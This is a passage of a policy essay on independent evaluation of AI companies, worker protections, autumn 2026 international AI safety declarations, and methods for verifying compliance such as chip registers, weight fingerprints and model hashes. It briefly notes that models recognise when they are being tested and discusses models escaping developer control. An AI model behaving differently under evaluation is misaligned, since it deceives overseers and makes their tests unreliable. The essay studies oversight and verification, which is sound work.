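Companies pay their own financial auditors, yet investors generally rely on the audits. METR depends less on the company it assesses for money, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its weakness is access, because Anthropic was able to drop a planned check halfway through the assessment. The check would have covered how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, which bears directly on whether the company acts on its stated priorities. METR therefore reached no conclusion on that question. A legal right of access would have prevented the company from withdrawing the check on its own.

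Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke all of METR's authority, and the two organisations are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of the team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.

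The November assessment counters part of the case Gyges made in September. METR publicly contradicted the wording of Anthropic's Risk Report and told readers how much evidence the company had removed, which a captive evaluator would probably not have done. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Gyges has a point about staffing, though. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size.

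Anthropic has since widened METR's access. Under the criteria in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff now have company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company has no veto over their published risk analysis. This is a real gain, but the right to redact can matter almost as much as a veto, because a company may still be able to remove the reasons for a conclusion it cannot block.

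Evaluators who hold several companies' secrets are also targets for thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, treats both events as near misses, and has increased its spending on security (METR, 2026). Developers can fairly ask for strong security before they open their records, though they could also use security concerns as an excuse to keep evaluators out.

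Even a fully independent evaluator would lack an agreed standard like the accounting rules used to check a company's books. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. It may therefore be premature to talk of "auditing" them. For now, much of an evaluator's assessment is expert judgment, and readers need to see the evidence behind it, so the redactions are more damaging than they would be in a field with established tests.

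The pool of experts is small. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and provides technical assistance to the EU's AI Office. A regulator that hires the same specialists as the companies gains knowledge it badly needs, but it may also overlook whatever those specialists overlook.

### Staff who speak up

An evaluator gets much of its information from employees, who can say which records to ask for and whether the official account is complete. If employees fear for their jobs, the evaluator will hear mainly what managers want it to hear.

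On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

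Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while discussing safety with an evaluator. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, colleagues who don't know exactly what was allowed may say less.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

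A private evaluator such as METR is not on the list of people staff may report to, so an employee could be legally protected for telling the Attorney General about a danger but not for telling the evaluator the company invited to look for it. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and European whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, though this may be of little use to a researcher in San Francisco.

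Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list. In the contract that gives an evaluator access, companies could also name the topics that staff may discuss without permission and the few details, such as passwords or unreleased training methods, that they must clear first. Employees would then know the rules before they spoke, and a company that dismissed one of them for speaking would have to show which rule the employee broke.

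## Whether an international body could verify safety practices

A regulator in Brussels can demand a company's records, but governments elsewhere have to rely on what the regulator or the company tells them. In autumn 2026, political leaders issued three international texts on this problem. One raised the possibility of a new institution to "enable verification", which means checking, without relying only on their word, that states and companies keep their agreements.

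### The texts of autumn 2026

The most ambitious proposal is the Call for Control, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls for mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified outside evaluators to assess the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Agreeing to explore an institution would not commit members to creating one, and testing would become mandatory only where governments passed laws requiring it.

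Leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Call at its launch, as did the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government published it a day later with 21 countries as signatories. Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* adds South Korea to the countries that had not signed, but warns against treating a missing signature as opposition. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for example, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

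Companies also signed the Paris declaration, which came out of a meeting that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted on 9 November. In Government.nl's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keep ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets a company decide that a test would be inappropriate. Oversight stays with national authorities. The signatories agree only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help.

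The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI. The declaration stayed open for signature. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text is too weak.

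The wording also differs. The Dutch text and the host's own version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the matters that need immediate results, while the Canadian text omits the word. Canada may have published an earlier draft, but Canadian and Dutch readers would get different ideas of what their governments had agreed.

At the third meeting, which Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to negotiate a framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. Xinhua's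 *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants the framework within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to get it finished.

The summit's own Call to Action is mostly about building AI capacity. It urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI skills and institutions in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of computing power and supported an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Finland's minister at the summit, Lulu Ranne, saw this as a sign that the summit had heeded the Call for Control (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*).

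| | Call for Control | Paris declaration | Bridgetown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Mandatory before release | "Where appropriate" | Independent evaluation, details open |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious ones | Alerts between companies and governments | More openness about incidents and near misses |
| International body | Explore one that can enable verification | None proposed | Independent oversight, form undecided |
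| Deadline | None | None | One year for the framework |
| Backing | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch, 21 countries a day later | Six countries on Canada's list, nine on the Dutch list | A summit of more than 250 representatives |

### Washington and Beijing

An international inspectorate would have little to inspect unless the United States and China took part. President Trump opposes global control of AI, but his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussion. Bessent's participation and the American dialogue with Beijing suggest that the administration is more willing to talk directly to other governments than to give an institution authority over American companies.

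China wants more international governance of AI, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. He presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries. Such a body could publish standards and train regulators without entering data centres. Verification would require China to open its laboratories to foreigners, and its support for a cooperation body is little evidence that it would agree to this.

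Governments do not need to trust each other for verification to be useful. The Soviet Union and the United States began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, because they lacked that trust. They needed a rule that both preferred to no rule, and a way to detect cheating. For AI, how to detect cheating is a technical question that researchers have begun to answer.

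### Counting chips

Large training runs are the easiest thing to verify because they need a lot of equipment. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, on chips that each sustain an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

chips needed = 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

A data center with about 32,000 AI chips would draw 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. This assumes about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling. Satellites can photograph a building of that size and its cooling equipment. The electricity company knows about the connection, and only a few firms make suitable chips, so their sales records would show where large numbers went.

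None of this reveals what the chips are doing. The same chips could be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. An outside observer also can't count the operations in a training run, or see what data the developer uses, what the model can do or whether anyone has tested it. A developer could also spread the run over several sites, which would slow it somewhat, or use fewer chips for longer.

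| Training run (same kind of chip) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10^26 operations in 180 days | 16,000 | 22 MW |
| The same capability in 90 days, a year later | 5,300 | 7.5 MW |
| 10^25 operations in 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| The same capability in 90 days, two years later | 900 | 1.2 MW |

The rows for later years are based on the assumption that better algorithms cut the necessary compute sixfold a year. Such improvements also make legal compute thresholds outdated. A 45-megawatt site is hard to hide, but a one-megawatt site could fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. Chip counting would therefore work best for what the largest developers are doing now, and would give other countries perhaps a year or two before smaller operators could do the same undetected.

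### Looking inside a data centre

To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors need information from inside the building. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out one procedure:

1. Chip makers report who buys each advanced chip, and the inspectors keep a register.
2. From time to time, each chip stores a short digital fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
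3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the program and intermediate copies of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
5. The developer shows which recorded run produced each fingerprint, and the inspectors repeat small parts of that run to check that the record is genuine.

Random checks can be surprisingly cheap. Suppose a country has declared 2 million chips and a developer secretly uses 32,000 of them, or 1.6%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check n chips, their chance of finding at least one from that run is

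1 − (1 − 0.016)^n

Inspectors need to check about 190 chips for a 95% chance of finding the forbidden run. A smaller run, on 3,200 chips, would take about 1,900 checks, which is still manageable. But the calculation works only if the fingerprints have not been falsified and every chip is on the register. Inspectors who sample declared chips cannot find a run on smuggled ones.

Chips do not yet have the tamper-proof features that chip-based verification needs. In the RAND report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, so that verification would not depend on any one technology. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once.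 They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but that much of the technology has yet to be built or stress-tested.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that whether states can reach an agreement may depend on whether they can tell if others are complying. If so, governments have reason to pay for verification technology before they agree on any rule. Guterres's one-year deadline looks long enough for common definitions, a register of large data centres and a shared form for incident reports, but far too short for tamper-proof monitoring.

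### Checking tests, procedures and incident reports

Inspectors would have to check a company's test results, safety procedures and incident reports to learn how carefully it treats the finished model, because they could learn little about that from chips.

The simplest way for a company to cheat on test results would be to test one model and release another. Inspectors can prevent this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight changes the code. The company gives inspectors the hash of the model it tested, and they later compare it with the hash of the model in use, without seeing the weights. They could also repeat a random sample of the tests on the company's premises. A matching hash proves that the company used the model it tested, but not that the tests were good. The problems that government testers have found, such as models recognising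 tests, would remain.

Inspectors could easily check some procedures by asking for a demonstration. The Paris signatories promise that they can shut down their models, so inspectors could pick a model in internal use, ask the company to stop it, and time the shutdown. They could also ask an employee to show how they would report a dangerous result, then check whether earlier reports led to any action. Other procedures leave less evidence. A company can show minutes of a meeting at which managers discussed a risk, but inspectors would struggle to establish whether the discussion influenced the decision.

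The problem with incident reports is the ones that never arrive. Biologists face something similar when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Inspectors could compare a company's reports with those from an independent source, such as customers and security researchers. If the company reported 40 incidents, the other source found 30, and 12 appear on both lists (invented figures), then

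estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The company would have reported about 40% of its incidents. The method assumes that neither source influences the other and that all incidents are equally easy to find. Incidents inside a laboratory are harder to find because customers never see them, so the true total would probably be higher. Whistleblowers are the best available source for these internal incidents.

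### Nuclear inspection

People who propose an AI inspectorate often have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. They do it mainly by bookkeeping, backed by seals, cameras and their own measurements. For each site they calculate

unaccounted material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − measured closing stock

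A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 15 and has 104 left is missing one kilogram. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could build a bomb.

The same calculation works for chips. A country that starts the year with 200,000 advanced chips, buys 50,000 and scraps 10,000 should have 240,000. If it can show inspectors only 208,000, then 32,000 are missing, which is enough for the training run above. The calculation doesn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the count would be the same after the theft.

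The IAEA's main failure was not detecting undeclared sites. Until the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. An AI inspectorate would need similar access from the start, and companies and armed forces would both resist granting it.

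The Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, from full inspections. They promised to negotiate disarmament, while nearly every other country promised not to build nuclear weapons. This exemption would be a poor fit for frontier AI, since the United States and China are the two countries most worth inspecting. An arms control agreement between the two, with mutual inspections, would be a closer model than the IAEA.

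### Aviation audits

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited the national authorities that inspect airlines, rather than inspecting airlines itself. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and fixing problems.

ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but other countries act on its findings. In 2015 it audited Thailand and warned of serious weaknesses in how the country certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand reorganised its regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

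An AI version would leave company secrets with national regulators. International auditors would read a regulator's files, look at how it handled a sample of cases, and perhaps accompany its staff on an inspection. This would suit the Paris signatories, who left oversight to national authorities. It would also fit Guterres's view that no single model for managing AI risks suits every country, as reported in Xinhua's Chinese-language account of Bridgetown.

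National aviation authorities existed long before ICAO began auditing them, but few countries have an AI regulator established enough to audit. The EU's AI Office only recently gained its powers, and the United States relies on voluntary federal testing and a few state laws. China requires companies to register public AI services with its internet regulator, whose priorities include political censorship as well as safety. An audit would usefully reveal these gaps, but a poor grade would affect the United States less than ICAO's affected Thailand.

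### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose combining audits with stronger consequences. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies or models. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling advanced chips to those countries. This would give governments an economic reason to regulate their developers properly, even if they cared little about the risk.

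Macron suggested something similar in his message to the Bridgetown summit, arguing that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris declaration. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked whether her government should be able to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency. She replied that this "has to be a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports.

The two-country example from earlier shows how large the consequences would have to be. A country that races saves the cost of precautions, c, and gains r from its careful rival, but suffers an expected loss of d from the added danger. If inspectors catch it with probability q and it then loses p in trade, it will be careful when

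d + qp > c + r

With d = 4, c = 3 and r = 2, the expected penalty qp has to exceed 1. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the trade loss must exceed 4, or 40% of the 10 that AI is worth to the country each year. If better verification doubled the chance of detection, the necessary penalty would halve. This matters because few governments would impose a severe penalty on the United States or China.

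Smaller countries would be much easier to punish. They could lose access to markets because they can't afford a regulator, even if nobody there trains frontier models. A fair scheme would exempt them or pay for the regulator, perhaps through Guterres's proposed fund for AI capacity-building. Customs officers would also have trouble enforcing the rules, because AI isn't physical cargo and an exporter could deny that an uncertified model had helped design its cars.

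### How the models compare

| | Nuclear inspection | Aviation audits | Certified jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast change | Weak: rights of access take years to renegotiate | Better: national rules can change between audits | Mixed: a certificate can outlast its evidence |
| Trade secrets | Weak: foreigners enter data centres | Strong: they mostly stay with the national regulator | Strong, for the same reason |
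| National security | Weak: the leading states would want exemptions | Avoids the problem by leaving out military use | Also leaves out military use |
| Software that copies freely | Can count chips but not copies | Relies on national checks before release or theft | Can punish lax control but not reverse a leak |

Even the most flexible international bodies set standards too slowly for AI. ICAO typically takes about two years to turn a proposal into an adopted standard, while AI developers release stronger models every few months. An international AI body would do better to set stable duties, such as testing models before internal use and reporting any that escape their developers' control, and let technical committees update the tests every few months.

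None of the three solves the problem of copying, because inspectors can't prove that every copy of a published or stolen model is gone. They would have to confirm that testing and security were adequate before the weights left the company. This seriously limits any agreement that allows open-weight models near the frontier. The Paris signatories only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove such models' safeguards.

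Leaving out military AI would make an agreement easier to reach but less reassuring. The 1944 convention behind ICAO excludes military aircraft, which does little damage because fighter jets and airliners are easy to tell apart. But the same AI model can have both military and civilian uses, so a government could move a forbidden training run into a defence laboratory, where ICAO-style auditors or a certifying body couldn't inspect it. Chip accounting would at least show that the equipment had gone there.

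Audits of national regulators look like the best place to start. They would reveal few secrets and need no new hardware, and other countries could join before the United States and China did. But only inspections of large data centres could reassure those two governments about each other, and these would require a separate agreement.

### Would it do more harm than good?

A certificate could make people less careful. Suppose 20% of developers have a serious hidden weakness and inspectors find 60% of such weaknesses, without false alarms (invented figures). Among developers that pass, the share with a serious weakness is

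(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 9%

The inspection has more than halved the risk, but one in 11 approved developers is still dangerous. If customers and governments treated approval as proof of safety and dropped their own precautions, they could be worse off than before. The same is true of aircraft and medicines, and hardly anyone thinks inspections of those should stop. But regulators of aircraft and medicines can compare their approvals with a long record of accidents and side effects. An AI body would have no such record for catastrophes, so it should publish what it checked and what its inspectors missed in trials with planted weaknesses.

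Inspections could also protect the largest companies from competition. If compliance takes 20 staff at $250,000 each, it costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half for one that earns $10 million. Small firms don't run 32,000 chips, so with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the burden would fall almost entirely on companies that can afford it. The objection is much stronger at a threshold of 10^25, where a training run costs about $14 million on the earlier assumptions. Governments could pay for inspections of smaller developers and keep current frontier companies from writing the standards.

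Inspections could be used for spying, as they have been before. In 1999, newspapers revealed that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to listen to Iraqi military communications. AI inspectors could take something even more valuable, such as a training method or a model's weights. Monitoring equipment can also raise suspicions. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips contained a back door, which the company denied.

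Arms control researchers have partly solved the problem of verifying a claim without exposing secrets. Britain and Norway worked on ways to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead without revealing the warhead's design. They built a device that takes the measurement and shows only a green or red light. Both sides have to examine such a device beforehand, so that the inspectors can trust the result and the inspected country can be sure that nothing else is revealed. An AI version might report only whether a training run stayed below an agreed compute limit. This approach is easier when inspectors have fewer questions to answer, so it suits a compute limit much better than a judgment about whether a company's safety culture is good.

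If no American or Chinese developers took part, an international body would cover at most about 12% of notable models, by the UN panel's count for 2025, and its careful members might fall behind. Supporters can reply that some members control things the leading developers need. The Netherlands, which signed both the Call for Control and the Paris declaration, is home to the chip equipment maker ASML, and every large AI company cares about access to the European market. But the United States also has leverage over ASML, because the company depends on American components, and the Dutch government would have to be willing to use its position against an ally.

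A verification system can also start operating before the main powers accept a binding rule. The treaty that bans all nuclear test explosions opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Its monitoring stations operate anyway, and they detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. However, a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and a training run produces no such signal. The nearest AI equivalent would be a shared register of chips and large data centres. Willing countries could begin one with their own sites, sales records and satellite images before others agree to inspections.
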